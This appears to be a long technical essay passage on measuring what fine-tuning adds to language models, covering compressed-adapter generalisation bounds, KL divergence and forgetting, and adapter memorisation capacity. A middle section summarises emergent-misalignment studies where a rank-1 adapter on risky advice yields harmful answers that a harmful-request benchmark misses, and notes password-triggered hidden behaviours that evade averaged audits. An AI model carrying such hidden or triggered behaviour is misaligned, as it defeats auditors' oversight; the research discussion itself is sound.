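With probability at least 1 − ε, the true accuracy is no lower than the measured accuracy minus a margin t. The full theorem makes this margin slightly larger because C is not fixed beforehand and because a language model samples its answers randomly. Zhu and colleagues treat this randomness as a list of random numbers drawn independently of the adapter, so each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the list and the adapter.

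The margin shrinks only if the description is short, but very small adapters are hard to train directly. So the researchers first trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The base model wrote answers with the TinyLoRA adapter attached, and training moved the probabilities it gave each token toward those it gave with the larger adapter. The TinyLoRA adapter has 16 values in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in total. Finally, the researchers rounded each value to one of five levels and compressed the resulting list.

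The compressed adapters kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' accuracy. Putting the paper's figures into its formula, with ε at 5%, gives these margins:

| Domain | Training problems | Adapter size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

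In every domain, the guaranteed accuracy was between 9 and 51 points higher than the base model's accuracy. About 2 points of each margin come from measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems instead of all of them.

The table also shows why parameter count is a loose proxy for bits. All four adapters have 3,984 trained values, yet the one for database queries takes more than twice as many bits as the one for programming. In the programming and general-knowledge adapters, over 80% of the values ended up at a single level close to zero, so those lists of values compress well.

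A short description gives a useful guarantee only when there are enough training examples. RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers for judging paraphrases took up fewer bits than the adapter for mathematics but guaranteed almost nothing, because the paraphrase task had too few examples. Without compression, however, no realistic amount of data would have helped. The larger adapters took up 14,796 times as many bits on average, which would put the margin for mathematics far above 100 points.

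The guarantee covers all possible adapters at once, so it holds however the researchers found theirs. They could therefore use a much larger adapter during the search and count only the bits of the small one at the end. The training method still affects how good the guarantee is. When they trained TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning, without a larger adapter to imitate, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. The guarantee also depends on the decoder, meaning everything needed to turn the compressed list back into a model, including the base model, the places where the adapter attaches, and the random matrices that TinyLoRA uses. Zhu and colleagues count all of it as zero bits because they fixed it before training, identically for every adapter. They picked the best of ten possible numbers of levels afterwards, so they added 4 bits for that choice.

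That justification is sound for the adapter's design but less certain for the base model. The proof requires the base model to be independent of the training problems, and many of those problems come from public collections. If Qwen's developers used some of them in pretraining, the model could do better on them than on new problems, and the margin would not account for that difference.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method gives the base model new capabilities that generalise. The guarantee supports the claim that they generalise, since it concerns accuracy on new problems from the same source, but it doesn't show that the capabilities are new. Zhu and colleagues drew each token at random when they measured accuracy, the same setting in which Kulkarni and colleagues found that small adapters mostly made Qwen2.5-7B more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. For database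 queries, the training reward also penalised answers that lacked the required tags, so some of the gain there may come from learning the format. An 8,000-bit adapter could make answers more consistent or teach the format and have the same guarantee.

A developer who only wants to know how well a model will do on new problems can more simply test it on problems kept out of training. The adapter was chosen without them, so the formula doesn't have to allow for one of 2^C candidates doing well on them by luck, and C drops out. With 4,096 such problems, the margin would be a little over 2 points. Zhu and colleagues use this version to test each adapter in the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. The adapter trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's, while the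 one trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below it.

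## The case for measuring changes in behaviour

An update to a model's weights can change most of what the model writes even if it is small, or almost nothing even if it is very large. Users and auditors deal only with the outputs. On a behavioural view, the amount that fine-tuning added therefore depends on how the outputs changed, regardless of how many weights moved or how many bits it takes to store the update. This view avoids the main defect of measuring distance between weights, which is that rescaling a network can change the distance without changing the outputs.

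### KL divergence

The usual way to compare outputs is KL divergence. For a prompt x, it compares the base model's probabilities p0 with the fine-tuned model's probabilities p:

KL(p0 ‖ p) = Σ p0(y|x) · log₂( p0(y|x) / p(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode the base model's answers with the fine-tuned model's probabilities instead of its own. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Swapping the models generally gives a different number, as a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" shows:

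| Base model's probability of "yes" | Fine-tuned model's probability of "yes" | Forward, KL(p0 ‖ p) | Reverse, KL(p ‖ p0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 99% | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1% | 50% | 0.92 bits | 2.33 bits |

In the second row, for example, the forward divergence is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74. Forward divergence is large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving an answer that the base model often gave, and reverse divergence is large when the fine-tuned model often gives an answer that the base model rarely gave.

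Reverse divergence is directly linked to elicitation. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability s and the fine-tuned model always solves it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the reverse divergence is then at least −log₂ s. A model reaches this minimum by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the relative frequencies of the right ones. The minimum is about 10 bits if the base model succeeded once in a thousand attempts and 30 bits if it succeeded once in a billion. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples a tester would need from the base model to find a correct answer. This is close to Li and Liu's idea of accessible support, with the sampling budget expressed in bits.

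### Predicting what a model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues used KL divergence to predict forgetting, the loss of older abilities while a model trains on a new task. Forgetting differs from elicitation, but it provides an independent check on how much a model changed, because training does not use the tests that measure it.

In their language-model experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same prompts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as common sense and programming. As the score on the new task rose, the benchmark scores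 barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in the mathematics experiments, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the benchmarks.

To compare many possible predictors, the researchers needed a problem small enough to train on hundreds of times. They pretrained a network of about half a million weights on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. Any answer with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used supervised labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

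In this task, very different changes can produce the same score. The pretraining labels came evenly from all digits of the right parity, so when that parity was even, a network that had learned them perfectly would give each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. Fine-tuning could leave those probabilities unchanged or make the network always answer 0 in those cases, and it would score 100% on them either way. But the reverse divergence would be zero if the probabilities were unchanged and log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits if the network always answered 0.

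For each candidate predictor, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the summed differences in probability | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
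| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |

The most informative comparison is with the measure in the last row, which used clothing images to identify the weights that mattered for the old task. The KL divergence used only digits and still predicted the loss on clothing much better.

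Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the rank and sparsity of the updates. Every training method produced full-rank updates, so rank could not explain why some runs forgot more than others. Sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, and earlier researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared.

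This is evidence against drawing strong conclusions from the rank of a finished update. It does not test an elicitation budget, because the experimenters did not limit the rank or the number of trained parameters. Still, runs that were equally free to change the weights forgot very different amounts, so a measure of that freedom cannot explain the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers manipulated the divergence directly by constructing labels that were always correct but kept the base network's relative preferences among the correct digits. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers rather than outside answers. On the chemistry task, two methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the base model than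 two that used outside answers, whether or not the method also learned from mistakes.

The evidence is much stronger for the small network than for language models, where R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter in the language-model results to noise in their estimates. They compare their measure with weight-based measures only for the small network, and they do not explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage older abilities.

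### Mixed results in other models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. In one experiment, they had each model write answers before training, kept the correct ones, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused significantly more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. The result is hard to explain by KL divergence. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one these answers follow is the closest to the base model, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample makes a model favour those particular answers and so moves it away from the distribution they came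 from.

The source of the answers also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. This fits the behavioural account, since the large Qwen model's answers probably resemble what the smaller one would have written. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting, while models trained with GRPO stayed close to the base model.

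But the relation does not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models that had learned new information. On one dataset, larger divergence correlated moderately with more forgetting. On another, with biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was calculated from only six fine-tuned models, so neither result is firm.

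Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a clearer counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The model performed better on tests of its earlier abilities after the second stage than after the first, even though its outputs on those tests had diverged further from the base model's. The researchers suggest that preserving the model's internal circuits matters more than the size of this divergence. About 68% of the attention heads that the base model used for the science questions remained in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The study covers one model.

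### Equal scores after different changes

Two models can do equally well on the task they trained for and still differ in what else they can do. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, using large collections of code and mathematics. After instruction training on code, the best rank-256 adapter solved 49.8% of a set of programming problems and full fine-tuning solved 49.7%, but the adapter lost less of the model's common-sense and science ability. Lower-rank adapters forgot even less but also learned less, and rank 16 solved only 35.8% after four passes through the data. In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The fully fine-tuned code models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than the base model, with LoRA in between, a change that the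 share of correct solutions would not show.

Biderman and colleagues then measured the rank of the full updates after further pretraining on code, counting the singular directions needed to account for 90% of an update's squared size. Even after the first 250 million tokens, the number was 10 to 100 times as large as a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more training. This is weak evidence that full fine-tuning adds far more than an adapter can, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produced a similar spread of singular values, even though noise teaches a model nothing. Biderman and colleagues also caution that training may find a high-rank update when a low-rank one would have been enough.

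In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found a difference in the weights that accompanies such differences in forgetting. They compared the ten strongest singular directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all those of the base matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a strong direction an intruder dimension if it had a low similarity with every base direction. LoRA produced many of these in Llama-2-7B and RoBERTa-Base, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. An intruder dimension can still be a mixture of base directions, since a direction spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular ones has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

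All the RoBERTa models reached about the same accuracy on their tasks, but full fine-tuning generally damaged the model's predictions of pretraining text more than LoRA did. In a set of rank-8 LoRA runs on one task, all with the same number of trained parameters, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and some of these adapters caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning did. The correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97, but neither was clearly related to test accuracy.

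To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix:

W′ = W + (λ − 1) · σuvᵀ,

where W is the fine-tuned matrix, u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, a λ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Much of the intruders' strength was therefore unnecessary for the new task but harmful elsewhere.

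These experiments only partly support the behavioural view. They show that neither a task score nor a parameter count captures everything that fine-tuning changed. But Shuttleworth and colleagues could predict the forgetting from the weights alone. The weight-based measures that Shenfeld and colleagues tried may have failed because they were too crude, and a better one might do as well as comparing outputs. Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the updates, but it did not explain the differences in behaviour.

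### A rank-1 adapter and unrelated questions

A very small adapter can also change behaviour well outside its training task. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated their set-up with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a single rank-1 adapter and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice.

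To test the model, Rao and colleagues asked it eight harmless questions and sampled 50 answers to each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training on the risky advice began. A much larger adapter, with rank 32 on all the weight matrices they targeted, gave similar results.

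The adapter led the model to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. An auditor who tried only harmful requests would have missed the change.

Training on as few as 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the model again, so the earlier protection had come largely from the difference in length.

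### Choosing the inputs and the differences that matter

Output divergence has no single value for a model, because it depends on the prompts. The reply is to make the prompts part of the measure. A tester states a distribution of inputs 𝒟 and reports the average

E over x from 𝒟 of KL(p0(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)).

This figure is as definite as a distance between weights. To estimate it, a tester draws prompts from 𝒟, samples answers from the base model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for those answers.

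A small divergence also limits how much performance can fall on the same inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this limit for an old task from the KL divergence on that task's prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A divergence of 0.02 nats over the whole answer therefore limits the fall to 10 percentage points. The limit is often useless for long answers, because the divergences at each token add up. An average of 0.004 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 500 tokens, and the limit is then 100 points, the largest fall possible.

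The guarantee covers only the stated distribution, and even there it barely limits changes on rare prompts. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model behave quite differently after a password that occurs in one prompt in a million. If the divergence on those prompts is 20 bits, they add only 0.00002 bits to the average. The hidden behaviours that Kane and colleagues studied pose the same problem, since an auditor has to think to include the prompts that trigger them. An elicitation budget does not depend on the choice of prompt distribution, although testing what a model can do within the budget still requires choosing tasks.

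Style is a separate difficulty, because KL divergence treats any change in probability alike. A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on training models repeatedly, makes it possible to separate a change in success from other changes. If the base model succeeds with probability z and the fine-tuned model with probability α, then

KL(p0 ‖ p) = z log₂(z/α) + (1 − z) log₂((1 − z)/(1 − α)) + z · KL⁺ + (1 − z) · KL⁻.

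The first two terms depend only on the success rates. KL⁺ compares how the two models distribute probability among correct answers, and KL⁻ does the same for wrong ones. If success rises from 50% to 90%, that contributes 0.74 bits. Suppose also that, among both right and wrong answers, 90% of the base model's are short and 90% of the fine-tuned model's are long. This change in length contributes another 2.54 bits, more than three times as much as the improvement in accuracy.

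The same problem affects benchmarks used to measure forgetting, because a lower score may reflect a mismatch in format rather than a lost ability, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a scale on which 1 means that two models have the same pattern of similarities between texts. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the base model, while models with similar accuracy from supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. This makes it less likely that format explains the whole difference in benchmark scores, though a change in representation doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability either.

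A tester can reduce the influence of style by grouping answers before comparing the models, for example by the final number in an arithmetic solution. Grouping never increases the divergence, and with just two groups, right and wrong, only the success-rate terms remain. But someone has to decide which differences to ignore, and even one that seems safe to ignore can matter. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, answer length largely explained why the model appeared to resist a second round of misalignment.

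## What a parameter count leaves out

A parameter count treats all updates of the same size alike, although, unlike a behavioural measure, it does not depend on the choice of prompts. An elicitation budget of 40,000 parameters covers any adapter with 40,000 trained values, regardless of their precision, which matrices they change, and how the trainer chose the directions in which they move the weights. All three factors affect how much an update can add.

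### A whole dataset in one number

If numbers could have unlimited precision, a one-parameter budget would not limit how much data a model could fit. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula that reproduces any dataset, to any accuracy, by adjusting a single number α. One finds α by scaling the data to lie between 0 and 1, writing each value with τ binary digits, and joining all the digits into one long number.

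Suppose the data are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, and τ is 2. The binary digits are 11, 01 and 10, so α is 0.110110 in binary, or 0.84375. Its first two digits give the first value. Multiplying α by 4 moves every digit two places to the left, which gives 11.0110. Dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.0110, and its first two digits give 0.25. Repeating the step gives 0.5. In general, counting from k = 0,

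x_k ≈ 2^(kτ) · α mod 1,

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The error is always below 1/2^τ. Boué then replaces this digit-shifting with a smooth function that does the same job slightly less accurately:

f(k) = sin²( 2^(kτ) · arcsin √α ).

With suitable values of α, this one function draws animals, produces small colour pictures, and plays a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

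Boué encoded 95 daily values of a share index in a single parameter, α, with about 230 decimal digits. From the 96th day on, the formula gave random values, because α stores the data without capturing any pattern in them. Boué concludes that counting parameters is a doubtful way to measure a model's complexity and that measures based on compression may be better.

The objection is weaker for real adapters, because computers store each trained number in a fixed format, usually 16 or 32 bits. Encoding 1,000 values at 8 bits each requires an α of about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, while a 32-bit parameter can hold only four such values. An update with d parameters of b bits each can hold at most d · b bits, however it is trained. Boué's formula also needs a very large multiplier to bring the late digits of α to the front. Neural networks have no such built-in step, and a tiny change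 in a weight usually changes the output very little.

### How much of a parameter training uses

Trained models store less information than the number format of their parameters could hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added sequences, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision therefore increased the amount memorised by only 9%.

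Precision may matter more in the smallest adapters. Morris and colleagues compared number formats for TinyLoRA adapters of less than a kilobyte and found that 32-bit numbers gave the best results even at the same size in bytes, where the adapter had half as many parameters as a 16-bit one. The extra bits may have held useful information, or very small training steps may have been lost to rounding in the 16-bit formats.

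The number of bits per parameter also depends on what a model memorises, so no single rate converts every parameter count into bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random labels.

### Adapters of the same size

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-token method to adapters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and the whole sequence carried 704. After training, the researchers took the probability p(x) that the adapted model gave to a sequence x and counted the bits saved:

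m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x)).

For example, if the model could encode a 704-bit sequence in 200 bits, the adapter had stored the other 504. The average saving on random sequences that the model had not trained on never exceeded 0.25 bits.

Most of the measurements used a base model of 2.2 million weights, which Tan and colleagues had pretrained on Wikipedia articles. They trained each adapter for up to 256,000 steps. Multiplying their results per parameter by the parameter counts gives the totals in the last column:

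| What training adjusts | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
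| Prompt tuning | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains vectors, here 190 of them, that the model processes before the input as if they were words. It trains about as many parameters as the three LoRA adapters above it but stored at most a tenth as much. Among those three, the adapter with the highest rank stored the least because it was on the attention matrices. With adapters on all matrices, going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23, so each parameter stored more on average.

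Tan and colleagues suggest that MLP adapters store more per parameter than attention adapters because they act more directly. An MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at the position where it predicts the next token, while an attention adapter changes how the model averages information from earlier positions. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, where an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and an attention adapter of about the same size stored 0.53. At a higher learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing, so part of the gap may come from the optimiser. The researchers accept that other settings might narrow it.

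The figures are also lower bounds. At the end of the longest runs, stored bits in the small base model were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time. Measurements after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% below the final ones, so someone who stops training early will underestimate how much an adapter can hold.

### Storage without pretraining

Pretraining turned out to matter little for how much random data an adapter could store, although an initial comparison suggested a large effect. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to their pretrained model and to a copy with random weights. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter in the pretrained model and 0.71 in the random one.

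The cause was the scale of the model's final scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. In the random network, the highest score an adapter could produce for a token was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. The token's probability could then be at most

e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%.

Encoding a token with a probability of 2% takes about 5.5 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of the 11 bits. Pretraining had raised the highest possible score to about 27, which allows a probability close to 100%. Tan and colleagues then trained one more number, which multiplied all the scores. With this multiplier, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter in the random network and 2.96 in the pretrained one.

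The pretrained model may do slightly worse because it starts with strong predictions fitted to real text. Before the adapter was trained, the model needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a 704-bit random sequence, so the adapter had to remove that excess before any further reduction counted as a saving.

These experiments trained low-rank updates to the network's inner matrices. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a random network stored 0.4 bits per trained parameter when only its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) were trained, compared with 2.9 for a fully trained network. This and the prompt-tuning result suggest that parameters outside the inner matrices each store much less.

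An adapter on a random network can hold as many random tokens as one on a pretrained network, but it would need far more bits to make the random network solve arithmetic problems. Capacity limits how much information training can add, and how useful a given amount of information can be depends on the base model.

### From rank 1 to 13 parameters

A rank-1 adapter sounds very small, but in a large model it can hold a great deal. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the weight matrices of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million parameters. A rank-1 adapter would have a sixteenth as many, or 2.5 million. At 2 bits per parameter it could store

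2,500,000 × 2 = 5,000,000 bits,

or about 0.6 megabytes. That is enough for roughly 150,000 random ten-digit phone numbers. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters at 16 bits hold at most 208 bits, enough for six. Both adapters might count as tiny beside 7 billion weights, yet one can hold about 24,000 times as much as the other.

The estimate of 0.6 megabytes for a rank-1 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model is uncertain, because the largest model that Tan and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights. In that model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, and the amount was still rising. In three older models from the Pythia family, rank-1 adapters stored 0.7 to 1.3 bits per parameter after equally long training. The true figure could therefore be well above or below the estimate. The 208 bits, by contrast, are a strict maximum set by the number format.

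### The same adapter after two kinds of training

An adapter's capacity limits what a training run can store, but a run may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with GRPO. Both runs made three passes over the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 77% to about 94–96% with either method.

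To find how much the adapter had stored about those particular problems, the researchers measured how many bits it saved on the training answers and subtracted the saving on 2,000 new problems. This removes what the adapter had learned about addition in general. They also trained control adapters on other problems to correct for differences in difficulty between the two sets. After this correction, SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57. This three-to-one ratio is approximate because there were only three runs of each kind and the controls varied considerably. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held 4.4 million bits, so even SFT used less than 0.005% of that capacity for details of its examples.

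In a second task, the model had to find a field, such as an ID number, in a personnel record included in the prompt. Tan and colleagues hid secrets among the training examples. One example might ask for the code of user80400 and give the answer 49, although the code was not in the prompt. Some secrets were two-digit codes (6.6 bits each), and others were eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each).

| Secret | Times in the training set | Bits stored by SFT | Bits stored by GRPO |
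|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

Across all repetition levels, SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit numbers. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on new records. A tester could not tell from the parameter count or the task accuracy that only one of the two adapters contained secrets.

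GRPO failed to store the secrets because it learns only from answers that the model generates. The model made 1,536 attempts at each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. These few successes made the correct code slightly more likely. For the code that the model guessed correctly ten times, the number of bits needed to encode it fell by 0.48, but the code was still less likely than under a uniform guess among two-digit codes, so none of it counted as stored. The model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly.

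GRPO can still store specific answers if the model often produces them, as the 57 bits from the addition problems show. The comparison covers one small model and two artificial tasks, and the two methods used standard but different learning rates.

### Directions that already contain the answer

An adapter's trained numbers define an update only in combination with the frozen parts that turn them into one. Stevens and Su (2023), in *Memorization for Good*, used this dependence to build a cipher. The sender trains GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, in a random subspace until it reproduces a secret message exactly, then sends only the trained numbers and the prompts that bring out the message. A receiver who knows the random seed can rebuild the subspace's directions, apply the update and read the message. Anyone using the wrong directions gets gibberish.

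With 1,000 trained numbers, GPT-2 memorised 100 tokens of random bytes, or about 800 bits if each token is one byte. The seed was fixed before training and unrelated to the message, so the 1,000 numbers held all of the message's information. The random directions used to measure intrinsic dimension are also fixed before training and unrelated to the data, so the parameter count covers everything training added.

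The count no longer covers everything if the directions come from training on the task. The extreme case takes one line of algebra. Fine-tune all the weights, record the update Δθ, and use it as the only direction in a new run:

θ = θ0 + z · Δθ.

Setting z to 1 reproduces the fully fine-tuned model. By this method, every task has an intrinsic dimension of 1, no matter how much the model learned from full fine-tuning.

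Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, used a milder version. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight language tasks and saved a copy of the weights after each pass through the data. For each of the model's 12 main layers, they extracted the main directions along which the weights had varied across those copies, usually 32 of them. They then returned to the base model, froze these directions, and trained only the distances to move along them. The average scores over the eight tasks were:

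| Training of the 12 main layers | Directions per layer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | – | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| None | 0 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| Random directions | 32 | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| Directions from the same task's training | 32 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Random directions | 8 | 70.8 | 60.0 |
| Directions from the seven other tasks | 7 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Directions from all eight tasks | 8 | 82.5 | 85.8 |

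(For the largest task, Zhang and colleagues used 64 directions instead of 32.)

With 32 directions per layer taken from earlier training on the same task, BERT recovered 93% of the gap between leaving the main layers frozen and training them fully. With 32 random directions per layer, it recovered 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning takes place in tiny subspaces that suit the task. That may correctly describe the path training follows, but as a measure of what training added, the count of 32 leaves out the information in the directions. Each direction is a list of about 7 million numbers, so storing all 32 would take 32 times as much space as storing the fine-tuned layer. Repeating the full fine-tuning could recreate them, but that requires the task's training data.

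The bottom rows help show where the useful information came from. With BERT, the eight chosen directions beat eight random ones by 12 points, and leaving out the direction from the task being tested removed 6 of those points. With RoBERTa, it removed 10 of 26. Much of the remaining advantage seems to have come from training on related tasks. With directions from the seven other tasks, BERT scored 75.2 on RTE, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while full fine-tuning on RTE gave only 66.9. This is probably because one of the seven directions came from MNLI, a much larger set of similar questions. But adding RTE's own direction lowered the score to 67.0, so this one case is weak evidence.

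The number of directions also leaves out some of the parameters trained in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained the embeddings and the final classifier freely, and these together contain over 20 million weights. This is true of every row in the table, so comparisons between rows are fair, but the total of 384 directions (32 in each of 12 layers) cannot be compared with a d90 that covers the whole model. In each layer, the researchers also trained 16 separate sets of 32 numbers and averaged them to make the results more stable, so each layer had 512 trained numbers but only 32 degrees of freedom.

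TinyLoRA's directions lie between these two cases because they depend on the base model's weights but not on the task's examples. Anyone with the base model and the seed can recompute them. They may well be more useful than random directions. Morris and colleagues note that LoRA-XS, which also takes its directions from the frozen weights, does better in practice than randomly initialized LoRA. This advantage is legitimate for a measure of elicitation, because anything useful in those directions was already in the base model.

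Even with such directions, the same number of parameters can give different results. Morris and colleagues found that when several matrices have to share each trained number, grouping neighbouring matrices of different types gave higher scores than grouping matrices of the same type, with the same number of parameters.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Researchers often train an adapter many times and report the best run. One might suspect that this choice adds information about the task that the count misses. It does, but very little. Suppose that a trainer draws up a list of N possible set-ups before training, tries them all and keeps the best. Someone with the same list can identify the winner from its position, which takes at most log₂ N bits:

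| Number of runs | Extra bits at most |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 4.4 |
| 2,098 | 11.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

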